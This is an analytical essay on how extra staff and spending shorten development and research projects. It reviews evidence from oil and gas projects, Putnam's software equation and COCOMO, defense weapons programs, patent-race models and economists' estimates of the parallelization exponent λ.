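In the largest test of time compression diseconomies, the extra costs of finishing a project faster, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated time-cost elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. Their paper, *Time compression (dis)economies*, found such diseconomies in only 12% of the projects, or about 55. The other 88% or so had a negative elasticity, meaning that they would have cost less if they had gone faster. On average, finishing a project one month earlier would have cut its cost by $6.3 million.

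Teece had reported the opposite for plant construction, where all the estimated curves showed cost rising with speed. The method may explain part of this, because Teece assumed that going faster costs more, and the usual curve cannot slope the other way as long as φ is positive. A manager who imagines speeding up a project may also assume it would otherwise run smoothly, and leave out the delays that made the real one both late and expensive.

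The $6.3 million figure doesn't convert into a single η, because ε also depends on a project's cost and length. For a $500 million project lasting 36 months, ε would be about −0.45 and η about 1.8. For a $200 million project of the same length, the $6.3 million saving would be larger than an average month's spending, so the project would finish sooner while spending less per month. The formula would then give a negative η, as it did for the Japanese firms.

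Something other than extra effort must shorten a project like the second one. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida attribute the unrealized savings to inefficiencies and frictions. For example, if work has stopped because a permit or component is late, getting it sooner saves both time and the cost of an idle crew, but doubling the number of engineers saves neither. The oil and gas data are good evidence that companies often work more slowly than the cheapest speed, but weak evidence of a high η, since most of the gain may come from better management at the same level of effort.

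Another problem, which affects all comparisons of completed projects, is that badly run projects tend to be both late and over budget. Unless the estimates fully adjust for this, speed will appear to save money even if each project, run as well as its managers could run it, would have cost more on a faster schedule.

### From product development to open-ended research

The 0.33 to 0.5 range for η comes mainly from managers' judgments about modest changes to development projects. The true value could be higher or lower for research whose goal may be decades away or unreachable.

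The simplest correction is for the size of the change. Managers can judge what it would take to save a few months, but few have worked with ten times their usual staff, so the η values estimated from their answers are too high for large increases in staff.

Errors in the managers' answers are harder to correct for. A manager looking back on a finished product knows which design worked, and may imagine a faster project as one with more people on that design from the start. A team in a hurry would also have had to pay for designs that failed. Leaving out that cost makes speed look too cheap and η too high, and the error should be worse in research, where more approaches fail. But the managers who set the original schedule have a reason to defend it, and may exaggerate the cost of a faster one. Mansfield and colleagues' comparison of actual and ideal durations doesn't show which error is larger,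 because the ideal durations come from the same answers.

Samples of completed projects can hide most of the benefit of effort. Suppose a project with normal staff has a constant chance of success and takes ten years on average, and one with twice the staff takes five, so that η is exactly 1. A researcher collects only the projects that succeeded within five years. Those with normal staff took 2.3 years on average and those with double staff took 2.1, which gives an η of 0.13. Doubling the staff mainly raised the share of projects that succeeded within five years, from 39% to 63%, but this share cannot be calculated from a sample without failures. A forecaster who counts failed trials needs that chance of success. Leaving out failures can also cause the opposite error, if some projects failed because people rushed them. The data then omit the costs of those projects, and speed looks cheaper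 than it was. Where the goal is hard and most projects would eventually succeed if they kept going, the first error is probably larger, which would make the published values of η too low.

Much of the spending in these studies wasn't for research. In Mansfield's 1985 data, applied research made up 18% of the cost of an American innovation and 14% of a Japanese one. Tooling, manufacturing equipment and facilities took 23% in the United States and 44% in Japan, and much of the rest went to prototypes and starting up production and marketing. A company can often finish a factory sooner by buying a second machine or hiring another contractor, but it may have to wait months for a tool that only one supplier makes. Neither has a close parallel in work on a theoretical problem, so an η for the whole innovation could be too high or too low for the research alone.

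The developers of these products also knew, or had good reason to think, that their goal could be reached. They could list most of the jobs in advance and assign people to them, which should make extra staff more useful than in a field where nobody knows what to do next. Teece's higher values of ε for new technology support this, and suggest that an η from ordinary development is too high for research. But a project with a known goal also has to complete a particular set of jobs, some of which must follow others. In a search among many independent long shots, any single success is enough and η in Scherer's model is close to 1, so the industrial estimates would be too low for that kind of field. They fit better where reaching the goal takes a long series of steps that each depend on the last, though even there 0.33 to 0.5 is probably too high for a tenfold increase in effort.

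## Schedule equations for defense and software projects since the 1970s

The industrial estimates came from managers who imagined a faster version of a project they had already finished. Software planners needed estimates before work began, and in the 1970s they started fitting equations to records of completed projects. These equations relate a program's size to the combinations of staff and time that could produce it. The best-known one has an η of only 0.2, so doubling a team would shorten its project by 13%.

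### How a project's staff grows

A large development project usually starts with a few people, grows to a peak and then shrinks. In the early 1960s Peter Norden described this pattern with a formula from statistics, the Rayleigh curve. The consultant Lawrence Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, applied it to software after studying several hundred projects. It gives the number of people at work t years after the start as

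y = (K/T²) × t × exp(−t²/2T²),

where K is the total effort over the system's life, in person-years, and T is the time at which staffing peaks. Putnam treats T as the development time, because the customer usually receives the system at about the peak. Some 40% of K goes into development and the rest into later corrections and changes. Putnam's example is a program of 98,475 lines with a two-year schedule, for which K is about 59 person-years. The curve puts 4 people at work after three months, 13 after a year and 18 at the end of the second year.

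Dividing y by the effort still to come gives t/T², so the share of the remaining work that the team completes each month starts at zero and rises steadily. One interpretation is that early work reveals what else needs doing, so a large staff would have little to do on the first day. But the curve describes how managers staffed their projects, and it doesn't prove that faster hiring would have failed. As Putnam notes, many small projects keep a constant staff because of their contracts, and managers of large ones tend to add people late, once the need is obvious.

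### The fourth-power law

Putnam, in *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, connects the curve to the size of the program with what became known as the software equation:

S = A × K^(1/3) × T^(4/3).

S is the number of lines delivered, and A is a constant for the quality of the programmers' tools and methods. For a given program and given tools, K × T⁴ has to stay the same. Total effort then varies as the inverse fourth power of the schedule, which means that ε is 4. Average staff is total effort divided by T, so it varies as the inverse fifth power. Solving for T gives

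T ∝ E^(−1/5),

and η, measured in people, is 0.2.

In the example, finishing in 2.21 years takes 15.9 person-years of development work, and finishing in 1.81 years takes 35.4. Saving about five months therefore requires 2.7 times the average staff, 19.6 people instead of 7.2.

This program would take at least 1.81 years, however large its staff. Putnam found that K/T³ does not exceed about 15 in new, stand-alone systems, and combining this limit with the software equation gives the minimum. A program with twice as much code would have a minimum 35% longer. Because the minimum depends on S, even though η does not, someone who doesn't know how much work a goal requires can't tell how close a program is to the point where extra people stop helping.

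Putnam attributed the steep penalty to communication. Programmers have to turn vague ideas into exact instructions by talking to one another, and managers in a hurry run tasks that depend on each other in parallel. Fred Brooks had made a similar point in 1975 with Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

In this equation, better tools save much more time than extra people. Putnam estimated that buying a dedicated test computer raises A by a factor of 1.6. With the same average staff, the project would take 25% less time. Saving that much time by hiring would require 4.1 times as many people.

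### Evidence for the fourth power

In QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, a series from Putnam's own firm, Putnam recalls that the exponents came from a nearly homogeneous set of projects. It was also a small one. The Shape of Code's *Putnam’s software equation debunked* (2024), a post on a software engineering blog, traces them to a chart of 13 projects. The chart compares productivity, S/K, with a quantity that Putnam called difficulty, K/T². A line through nine of the projects shows productivity falling as difficulty to the power −2/3, and multiplying both sides by K turns this into the software equation. If the power is −b, the same algebra gives

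η = (1 − b)/(1 + b).

η would be 0.33 if b were 0.5 and 0.11 if b were 0.8. Nine data points are a weak basis for choosing between these values.

A more serious problem is that effort, K, appears in both productivity and difficulty. A project that used a lot of effort for any reason will have low productivity and high difficulty, so the points tend to fall along a downward line even if effort and duration are unrelated. Suelmann (2014) ran simulations in *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law* and found that the method produces a trade-off where none exists. Even when size, effort and duration vary independently, the expected slope is −2/3, which gives the fourth-power law, if the standard deviation of log effort is 2.8 times that of log duration.

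Putnam had also compared the equation with an Air Force collection of more than 400 systems. The equation's slopes for effort, staff and duration against program size almost matched those in the data. But to cover all the systems, A had to range from about 600 to 14,000. Effort depends on the cube of A, so two programs of the same size and duration could differ in effort by a factor of more than 12,000. Almost any relationship between effort and duration would fit within a range that wide.

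Independent data have not supported the law. Ross Jeffery tested it in 1987 on 47 commercial projects, and The Shape of Code replotted his data and found no relationship between productivity and difficulty. In Jeffery's own regression, productivity varies as K^(−0.47) × T^(−0.05). For a fixed program size, this makes effort almost independent of duration, with ε about −0.09 and η about 1.1. This η is probably too high, because programs with the same number of lines can differ greatly in difficulty, which hides any extra effort needed to finish sooner, as it does in comparisons of industrial projects.

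Figures from Putnam's firm, QSM, suggest an η even lower than 0.2. According to *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression*, teams of 32 people used an average of 178 person-months on programs of 100,000 lines, while teams of 4 used 24.5. If average staff was the same fraction of the team in both groups, the large teams finished only about 9% sooner with eight times the people, an η of 0.05. Unmeasured difficulty has the opposite effect here and lowers the estimate, because managers give harder programs to larger teams, and the extra difficulty offsets the time the extra people save. The firm sells schedule-planning software, so it has an interest in finding that overstaffing wastes money.

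### COCOMO's schedule penalty

Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, came out in 1981 and has a milder penalty. The planner first calculates a normal effort and schedule from the program's size, then multiplies the effort by a penalty if the customer wants the program sooner. The *COCOMO Quick Reference* lists the original multipliers, and USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) defines the revised model. For a schedule cut to 75% of normal, the multiplier is 1.23 in the original and 1.43 in COCOMO II. With the COCOMO II value, the project uses 1.43 times the effort in 0.75 times the time, so average staff is 1.91 times as large, and

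η = ln(1/0.75) / ln(1.91) = 0.45.

In the table, each η compares the changed schedule with the normal one.

| Schedule, as a share of normal | Effort, original COCOMO | η | Effort, COCOMO II | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.23 | 0.58 | 1.43 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 1.08 | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 130% | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 160% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Putnam's equation would require 4.2 times the staff to cut the schedule to 75%, more than twice what COCOMO II would require. In QSM's series, Putnam acknowledged that other formulas either ignored the trade-off or gave it a weight of one, so that effort rises only in inverse proportion to the schedule. These formulas would have an η of 1 and 0.5, respectively.

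COCOMO II covers schedules only down to 75% of normal, so the 0.45 applies to a little less than a doubling of staff. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model* tries to extend the penalty to projects that need more than 25% compression. The penalty already gets steeper within the model's range, with η only 0.36 between 85% and 75% of the normal schedule.

The normal schedule lengthens with the size of the project. In QSM's *impossible region revisited*, it is about 2.0 times the cube root of effort, while the multiplier was 2.15 in Putnam's work and 2.5 in Boehm's. A project with eight times the effort of another therefore takes twice as long with four times the staff. Projects of different sizes are on different trade-off curves, so this comparison doesn't show how quadrupling the staff on either project would change its schedule.

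For a moderate speedup of a project with a known specification, COCOMO's range of 0.45 to 0.58 is more believable than 0.2. It also overlaps the top of the range from industrial development. The minimum duration in Putnam's equation deserves more attention than the exponent, although both come from schedules that managers chose.

### What makes weapons programs slow

The Defense Department has schedule records for hundreds of weapons programs, going back to the 1960s. Analysts have used them to study what makes a program slow, and have learned more about the effect of complexity than about the effect of money.

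In their RAND study *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, Drezner and Smith (1990) found that development times had apparently lengthened over the decades and that no single policy would shorten them. The length of the original plan, the factors behind it and the final schedule were not strongly associated, and some programs with short plans kept to them. They also found no relationship between cost growth and delay. Money may have no effect on speed, or two opposite effects may have canceled out. Programs that pay extra to stay on schedule have cost growth without delay, while programs in technical trouble have both.

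In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, Tate (2016) examined about 100 programs for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. The median cycle time had stayed at roughly eight years since the late 1980s. The programs that slipped most were those whose planners had promised a much shorter schedule than was usual for that type of weapon. More complex systems also took longer. Tate cites Gene Bearden's work on space probes, in which nearly all the partial and complete failures were missions that NASA had tried to develop faster than their complexity called for. Samples of completed projects leave out the losses from such failures.

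The median stayed steady while weapons became far more complex and more expensive to develop, so it doesn't show that effort is useless. In the formula T = Q/E^λ, the time T stays the same if the amount of work Q grows as fast as E^λ. Tate suggests that design and manufacturing capabilities roughly kept pace with complexity, partly because the Pentagon canceled programs that were too ambitious to finish. Between 1995 and 2009, only about a quarter of the Army's development spending went to programs that delivered anything to the field.

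Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department’s Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, examined whether the total defense budget affects how long programs take. In a database of more than 200 programs, the average time from formal start to first operational use was 6.9 years. Satellites took longer than other systems, and programs that entered the process at a later stage, often upgrades, took less time. Times did not differ significantly among the three military services. Programs that began while the total defense budget was rising took 9.6 months longer on average than those that began while it was falling, but this difference was not statistically significant. Dwyer concluded that changing the total budget is not an effective way to change program speed.

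That is a weak test of η. Most of the defense budget pays for things other than development, and in Dwyer's figures, research and development funding changed much less than the total. The comparison also ignores what each program received after its first year. Larger budgets might also fail to shorten programs because they add work. Tate found that the number of formal requirements was strongly associated with development time when budgets were growing and not at all when they were shrinking, perhaps because planners dropped requirements when money was tight. If λ is 0.5 and a program gets 30% more money, 14% more work cancels the time saved, and an analyst who compared budgets with schedules would find an η of 0 when the true value is 0.5.

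An earlier paper, *Productivity of Defense RDT&E* (Trozzo 1971), estimated how funding affects the number of new weapons rather than the time each one takes. It found that by 1970 the United States could expect one new aircraft a year for $1.5 billion in annual development spending and two for $1.8 billion. On these figures, 20% more money doubles the output, an elasticity of 3.8. If this were λ, researchers would be making one another far more productive as their numbers grew. More likely, much of the first $1.5 billion paid for equipment and general work needed anyway. The estimate also counts every new aircraft equally, however hard it was to develop.

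### Fast-track programs

Attempts to speed up weapons development have mostly changed the rules or the product, and seldom the staffing. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, Congress created a "middle tier" route that avoids much of the central Pentagon review. Dwyer found that programs that began under strong central oversight had shorter development times and smaller delays, which is a reason to doubt this approach. The Center for a New American Security (2025) reports that the average time and cost of fielding a major weapon grew significantly over the previous 15 years, while research and development took a growing share of the defense budget. The Pentagon was also choosing more ambitious systems, so this trend doesn't give a value for η.

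The quick programs on Tate's list had less work left to do. The Pentagon bought armored vehicles that already existed, put a proven rocket launcher on a proven truck, and accepted ordinary performance in most respects from the F-117A aircraft to get an urgently needed capability. The Predator drone began as a demonstration project, so engineers had solved many of its problems before the acquisition program formally started. Its official development time leaves out that earlier work. The longer period, which includes it, is the relevant one for a forecaster who counts from the start of sustained work, as with AGI since 1956.

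An Army review that Tate cites advised allowing 8 to 14 years for revolutionary weapons such as the atomic bomb, even when managers do everything right. The wartime bomb project took about three years at an enormous rate of spending. The range is therefore a forecast for programs with peacetime funding, not a minimum duration.

### Stretch-outs

When Congress or the Pentagon cuts a program's annual budget without canceling the program, it takes longer to finish. Planners call this a stretch-out. Stretch-outs should be good for measuring η because the budget changes while the product stays much the same. *The Costly Alternative to Controlling Cost*, a 1983 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the Air Force received less money than it had expected, so it bought fewer weapons and spread its programs over more years. Delays, overhead and inefficient production rates raised costs.

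In Senate testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, Hale (1987) gave figures for 40 weapons in production between 1983 and 1987. Procurement funding was 73% higher in real terms than in the previous five years, but this did not give each program the money its managers had expected, and the military bought an average of 84% of the quantities it had planned in 1983.

Hale also estimated that raising the production rate by half would lower the cost of each unit by between 5% and more than 25% for 13 systems. If the Air Force buys a fixed number of missiles 50% faster and each costs 12% less, the purchase takes two-thirds of the time and annual spending rises by a factor of 1.5 × 0.88 = 1.32. So η is ln 1.5 divided by ln 1.32, or 1.46.

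| System | Higher production rate | Lower unit cost | Higher annual spending | η for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-6B aircraft | 50% | 5% | 43% | 1.14 |
| Maverick missile | 50% | 12% | 32% | 1.46 |
| C-17 aircraft | 50% | 22% | 17% | 2.58 |
| MX missile | 60% | 29% | 14% | 3.69 |

All the values are above 1 because a factory's overhead continues for as long as production does. By the same calculation, cutting annual spending by 11% at Maverick's η would lower production to 84% of the planned rate and make the purchase take 19% longer.

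The highest values should be treated with caution. Contractors or the military services supplied 10 of the 13 estimates, and both had an interest in larger orders. When Hale's office analyzed budget data itself, it found a significant effect of production rate on unit cost for fewer than half the systems. Without such an effect, η is 1. The highest values are also for making more copies of a finished design, which development teams don't do, and the factories were running at about half their maximum rate.

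### When delay changes the budget

Managers of weapons programs, like managers in industry, often add people and money because a program is running late. This can change an estimate of η enough to reverse its sign.

Suppose several programs each plan to take eight years with 100 people, and the true η is 0.5. Half go as planned. The rest turn out to need twice as much work, so they would take sixteen years with the original staff. Managers add 50 people to each of these programs, which then finish in 13.1 years. The extra staff saved almost three years. But an analyst who compares the two groups would see 50% more people and a 63% longer schedule, and would estimate η as −1.2.

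Adjusting for the size of the original plan doesn't help, because all the programs had the same plan. The analyst would need to know how much work each program turned out to involve, and usually the only evidence of that is the effort and time it took. Software data and the contractor records that Lichtenberg studied have the same problem.

Trouble in a project can also reduce spending on it. The AMRAAM missile fell two years behind in development, and Hale reports that the military halted production of several other missiles because of quality problems. A lack of money did not cause the production shortfalls in those cases, so attributing the shortfalls in all 40 systems to budget cuts would overestimate the effect of funding. Hale thought budget cuts probably explained many of the other stretch-outs, but did not separate the two groups.

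Dwyer's comparison avoids most of this reverse causation, since no single program's troubles cause a national military buildup or a law that limits all federal spending. But it measures budgets so broadly that it could easily miss a real effect. One of its few significant results is that programs begun after the 2011 spending limits appear faster than those from the decade before. That result has another explanation, because any of the later programs that had finished by 2019 must have been fairly short, and for unfinished ones Dwyer had to use the Pentagon's own predictions.

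### Cuts and increases

Budget cuts probably lengthen a program by more than equal increases shorten it. In COCOMO II, a project with 1.6 times the normal staff finishes about 20% sooner (an η of roughly 0.5), while one with the normal staff divided by 1.6 takes 60% longer (an η of 1). Cutting staff below the normal level leaves total effort unchanged because each person still has plenty of separate work to do, whereas people added above that level get in one another's way.

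When effort is measured in money, fixed costs make cuts even more harmful. If a laboratory spends 40% of its budget on buildings and equipment it can't give up, and the rest on researchers, a 20% budget cut removes a third of the researchers. With an η of 0.5 for people, the project then takes 22% longer, which corresponds to an η of 0.91 for money. Restoring the budget would reverse this only if the same researchers came back.

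Contractors told Hale that stretch-outs sometimes forced them to lay off trained and experienced workers. If the sponsor of a ten-year program with 100 people and no duplication halves the staff for one year and then restores it, the program loses 50 person-years of work during the cut. If the replacements are half as productive in their first year, it loses another 25 and finishes nine months late. If the sponsor instead adds 50 people for one year, they are also new and contribute only 25 person-years, so the program finishes three months early. The cut has three times the effect of an increase of the same size, although λ is 1 in both cases.

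An elasticity measured on stretch-outs is therefore probably too high to predict how much a larger budget would shorten a project. A lasting increase should shorten it more than the one-year increase in this example, because the new people have time to become fully productive.

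## Research effort and the rate of discovery in economics since 1979

Planners who write schedule equations know roughly what they are building. Economists who study competition between inventors can't assume this, because nobody can list the tasks an unknown invention will require. In the 1970s they began to model research as giving some chance of discovery each year, without modeling the individual tasks. These models focus on the hazard rate, the chance of success per unit of time given no success so far.

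### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, asked how the number of rival firms affects the speed of innovation. In the model, n identical firms compete for a single invention. Each firm pays an amount x once, at the start, which gives it a hazard rate of h(x). The first to succeed wins the whole reward. The firms' chances are independent, and their hazard rates stay constant until one wins. A firm that has failed for ten years is therefore no closer to success than when it started.

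A constant hazard rate of h gives an expected time to success of 1/h. At a rate of 0.1 per year a firm expects to take ten years, and at 0.2 it expects to take five. If x is 1% higher, the expected time falls by a percentage equal to the elasticity of h, which is

x × h′(x) / h(x).

Loury allowed for increasing returns at low spending, but assumed that beyond some point each extra dollar adds less to the hazard rate h than the one before. The elasticity of h with respect to spending is exactly 1 where a firm gets the most hazard per dollar. At higher spending, Loury's assumptions allow any value between 0 and 1, so the model gives no estimate of the elasticity.

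In *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed Loury's model so that each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then x every year until one of them succeeds. Their x is effort per year, so the elasticity of h is η itself. In Loury's model, x is the whole cost of the project. If the elasticity of h there is a, then ε is 1/a, and the conversion formula gives η = a/(1 + a).

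Suppose a is 0.5. A firm in Loury's model that pays $40 million instead of $10 million doubles its hazard rate, which cuts the expected time from ten years to five. Its average spending rises from $1 million a year to $8 million, so η is 0.33. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm gets the same reduction by paying $4 million a year instead of $1 million, and η is 0.5.

A second identical firm halves the expected time in both models. In Lee and Wilde's model, both firms stop paying when either succeeds, so the second firm adds only its fixed cost to the expected total cost. Ignoring that fixed cost, η is 1. In Loury's model, the second firm spends all its money at the start, so the total cost doubles and η is 0.5. Real programs have both upfront costs like Loury's, such as a laboratory building, and yearly costs like Lee and Wilde's, such as salaries.

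How firms pay for research also affects how much they spend. As rivals enter, each firm spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's, although the first success comes sooner in both. Loury's firms end up where a is above 1 if there are increasing returns at first and new firms enter until profits reach zero, whereas Lee and Wilde's firms can cover their fixed cost only where a is below 1. An elasticity measured at real companies would therefore partly reflect how they pay for research and how many rivals they have, just as Mansfield's industrial elasticities partly reflected how much speed was worth.

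Loury also concluded that firms spend more than is best for society, because each one ignores how its own success would reduce the value of its rivals' research. Duplicated work wastes money but doesn't slow discovery, because the firms' chances of success are independent and their hazard rates add together.

In some later patent-race models, past research brings a firm closer to success. For example, a firm might succeed as soon as its cumulative research reaches a known threshold. Doubling its yearly research then halves the time to success, so η is 1, as it is in Lee and Wilde's model when h is proportional to spending. But a firm that has done 90% of the required research is close to success, whereas with a constant hazard rate past research doesn't shorten the expected wait. So a forecaster can't tell from η alone whether a long record of failure means that a goal is near.

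### The Jones production function

A patent race ends with one invention, but most technologies improve through many. Jones's 1995 model, the source of λ, describes this with a production function for ideas:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^φ.

As before, A is the level of technology, E is research effort and λ is the parallelization exponent. The rate of progress, dA/dt, is how much technology improves per year, and the constant δ (delta) measures how productive research is in general. The exponent φ (phi, unrelated to the φ in the industrial cost curve) is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when the level of technology is 1% higher. φ is positive if earlier discoveries make the next one easier overall, for instance by providing better tools, and negative if they make it harder overall because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

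If λ and φ are both 1, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers, as in many growth models before Jones. American data do not fit this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been stable or declining. Economists who write that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean that φ is below 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, improvements of a fixed absolute size get easier, but each 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

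Stepping on toes, meaning duplication among people working at the same time, lowers λ. This effect is separate from φ, which is low if earlier researchers have already solved the easy problems.

With constant effort, the time needed to raise technology from A₀ to A₁ is

T = (A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / ((1 − φ) × δ × E^λ),

or ln(A₁/A₀) / (δ × E^λ) if φ is 1. This is the earlier formula T = Q/E^λ with Q written out, so η equals λ whatever the value of φ. In the table, technology improves from 1 to 4, δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.5.

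| φ | First doubling of A | Second doubling | Total | Total with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 13.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 9.5 years |
| −1 | 15 years | 60 years | 75 years | 23.7 years |

A lower φ makes the project much longer, but ten times the effort divides the total by 3.16 in every row.

λ has another advantage for measurement. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that in some fields it isn't clear whether A should be a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. Switching from one to another changes φ, because it changes what counts as an equal step. It leaves λ alone, because E^λ still multiplies the rate of progress.

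### Why steady trends don't reveal λ

Suppose technology and effort both grow at steady percentage rates, g_A and g_E. Dividing the production function by A gives a growth rate of δ × E^λ × A^(φ−1). This stays constant only if the rise in E^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(φ−1), which requires

g_A = λ × g_E / (1 − φ).

The data give the two growth rates, whose ratio is λ/(1 − φ), but they don't give λ or φ separately.

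Under Moore's law, for example, chip density has grown by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found in the 2020 version of their paper that doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort has therefore grown by about 6.8% a year, so the ratio of density growth to effort growth is about 5.1. These trends fit both a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.81 and a λ of 0.25 with a φ of 0.95. But in a program with constant effort, doubling that effort would cut the time to a given chip density by half if λ is 1, and by only 16% if λ is 0.25.

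New drugs raise the same problem, but without a steady growth rate. In a 2018 presentation, Bloom and colleagues reported that effective research effort on drugs rose 14.8-fold between 1970 and 2015, while yearly approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 4.9, so yearly approvals tripled. If drugs had become no harder to find, λ would be ln 3 divided by ln 14.8, or 0.41. If they had become 3.5% harder to find each year, λ would be 1. The estimate also depends on the last year of data. In a 2019 appendix, Bloom and colleagues describe a ninefold rise in effort and an elevenfold fall in productivity by 2007, which means approvals had fallen slightly. With data ending in 2007, and assuming drugs had become no harder to find, the estimate of λ would be just below zero.

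The date when a growing program succeeds is also weak evidence about λ. In the earlier example of a sixty-year program with effort growing by 11% a year, lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 would reduce the time saved by doubling effort only from 6.6 years to 5.2.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout their main results. In the presentation, they gave three reasons: the choice affects only the size of the trends, so readers can adjust them to any λ they prefer; dividing research spending by wages already allows for differences in talent; and economists have not agreed on a value. They also reported results for a λ of 0.75, and noted that λ does not affect statements such as "research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant."

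That choice is reasonable for their question, but it means their figures can't be used as evidence about η. The table shows their result for the American economy since the 1930s, recalculated with other values of λ.

| λ | Rise in effort after crowding (E^λ) | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| 0.75 | 10-fold | 19-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.8-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.9-fold | 3.3-fold |

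Productivity falls in every row, so their conclusion that growth is getting harder to achieve doesn't depend on λ. The value of λ does affect how much of the 41-fold fall comes from crowding among researchers and how much from harder problems.

The speed at which research productivity falls is also a poor guide to difficulty. In the presentation, it fell by 6.8% a year for Moore's law and 5.5% for seeds, but the measured value of 1 − φ was only 0.2 for Moore's law, compared with 4.8 for seeds. Chip companies' research productivity fell quickly because they rapidly expanded their research.

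### Looking for changes in effort

Economists can separate λ from φ only when research effort departs from its trend. If a field's effort suddenly doubles, its rate of progress should immediately rise by a factor of 2^λ. When φ is below 1, growth then slows gradually toward its old rate as technology advances. Economists can estimate λ from the initial jump, but the eventual gain in technology depends only on the ratio λ/(1 − φ).

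Research effort seldom jumps, and when it does the data are often too noisy to show the effect. Erdil and colleagues hold that a measure of effort should at least explain progress better than a model in which λ is 0 and effort has no influence. They found that in many cases no available measure significantly improves the fit. This does not show that λ is 0, because a short record with smoothly growing effort will often fit a λ of 0 and a λ of 1 about equally well.

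The measured fall in research productivity depends partly on whose work is counted. For Moore's law, it ranges from 8-fold with a narrow measure of semiconductor research to 26-fold with a broad one, and is 347-fold if only Intel's research is counted. Chip density grew at the same rate in each case, so the whole difference comes from the growth of measured effort. A young company or field starts from a low base, so a narrow measure often grows much faster than all the research that contributed.

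Erdil and colleagues list other problems. Progress may depend on computers, instruments or results from neighboring fields. If these improve as effort rises, leaving them out of the estimate makes λ too high, because it then includes their effect. A change in patent law can alter the number of patents when research hasn't changed. If patents are the measure of effort, this makes λ too low, because measured effort changes with no effect on progress. Economists can't directly observe productivity, the usual measure of progress for a whole economy. They calculate it from a model whose results depend on assumptions about education, capital and prices.

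### Published estimates

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, which relates each study's result to its methods. The average estimate was only about 0.2. Putnam's software equation has the same η, but the evidence for the equation is so weak that the match means little.

Estimates vary widely around the average. They were higher in studies that measured research effort by labor and lower in studies that used population, but population is such a poor stand-in for research effort that those estimates deserve little weight. Estimates were also lower in samples limited to rich countries and higher in studies that included international links.

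Studies that used instrumental variables also found a higher λ. This technique uses only the variation in effort that comes from an outside cause, such as a tax change, and so is unrelated to how promising the research looked. The higher λ suggests that ordinary estimates are too low. Putting money into fields where discoveries were about to come easily would raise those estimates, but other errors probably lower them by more. Organizations may spend more on problems that prove difficult, as managers of late weapons programs do. Effort is also hard to measure, and if half of the measured variation is random error, a true λ of 0.5 will show up as 0.25.

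Delays have a similar effect. Research done this year may produce results five years from now, and a study that compares effort and output in the same year will miss most of them. For these reasons, 0.2 is probably too low for effort measured in people. However, Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias. If journals preferred clear positive results, the average of all estimates, including unpublished ones, would be even lower.

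The companion study *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found an average φ below 1 but close to it. Used together, the two averages overstate productivity growth. With a λ of 0.2 and a φ of 0.9, research effort growing at the American rate of 4.3% a year would raise productivity by 8.6% a year, several times its actual growth. This is probably because many of these studies measure ideas by counting patents. φ depends on the measure of progress, so a φ estimated from patents can't be used for productivity. It is safer to use a λ estimated from patents, provided that the average patent is worth as much in a crowded field as in an empty one.

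Studies of individual firms give higher values. In 1984, Jerry Hausman, Bronwyn Hall and Zvi Griliches published an analysis of patents and R&D spending at 128 American firms over seven years, and many economists later used their method. In a 1990 survey of this research, Griliches put the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D at roughly 0.3 to 0.6 when a given firm changes its spending. Comparisons between firms tend to give higher values, often near 1.

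Comparisons between firms are a weak guide to η, because a company with two product lines may do twice as much research as a company with one and get twice as many patents without reaching any particular goal sooner. Comparisons of the same firm over time avoid most of this problem, so their range of 0.3 to 0.6 is more useful. It includes the 0.33 to 0.5 from industrial projects. Delays and poor measurement still bias these estimates downward, and they are biased upward if a promising discovery leads a firm to file patents and raise its research budget at the same time.

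### Money that goes into wages

Goolsbee found that part of any increase in government research spending goes to higher wages, so an elasticity for people can be roughly converted into one for money. If estimates that ignore wages are 30 to 50% too high, 1% more money buys only 0.67 to 0.77% more research. An η of 0.5 for people then becomes 0.33 to 0.38 for money.

The wage increases also affected companies that received no government money. These companies had to pay their own scientists and engineers more, so Goolsbee concluded that government funding directly crowds out private research. A computer manufacturer, for example, hires electrical engineers from the same pool as a defense contractor. The article *rerouting the pork barrel* adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, got no such raises. An analyst who counts only government-funded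 research will miss the private research it displaced and overestimate how much a larger public budget speeds up the whole field.

A single company can usually double its staff without raising the market wage, but a whole field can't, at least until universities have trained more people. Spending should therefore outgrow the number of researchers by more in a sudden national program than in one firm's expansion or in growth spread over decades.

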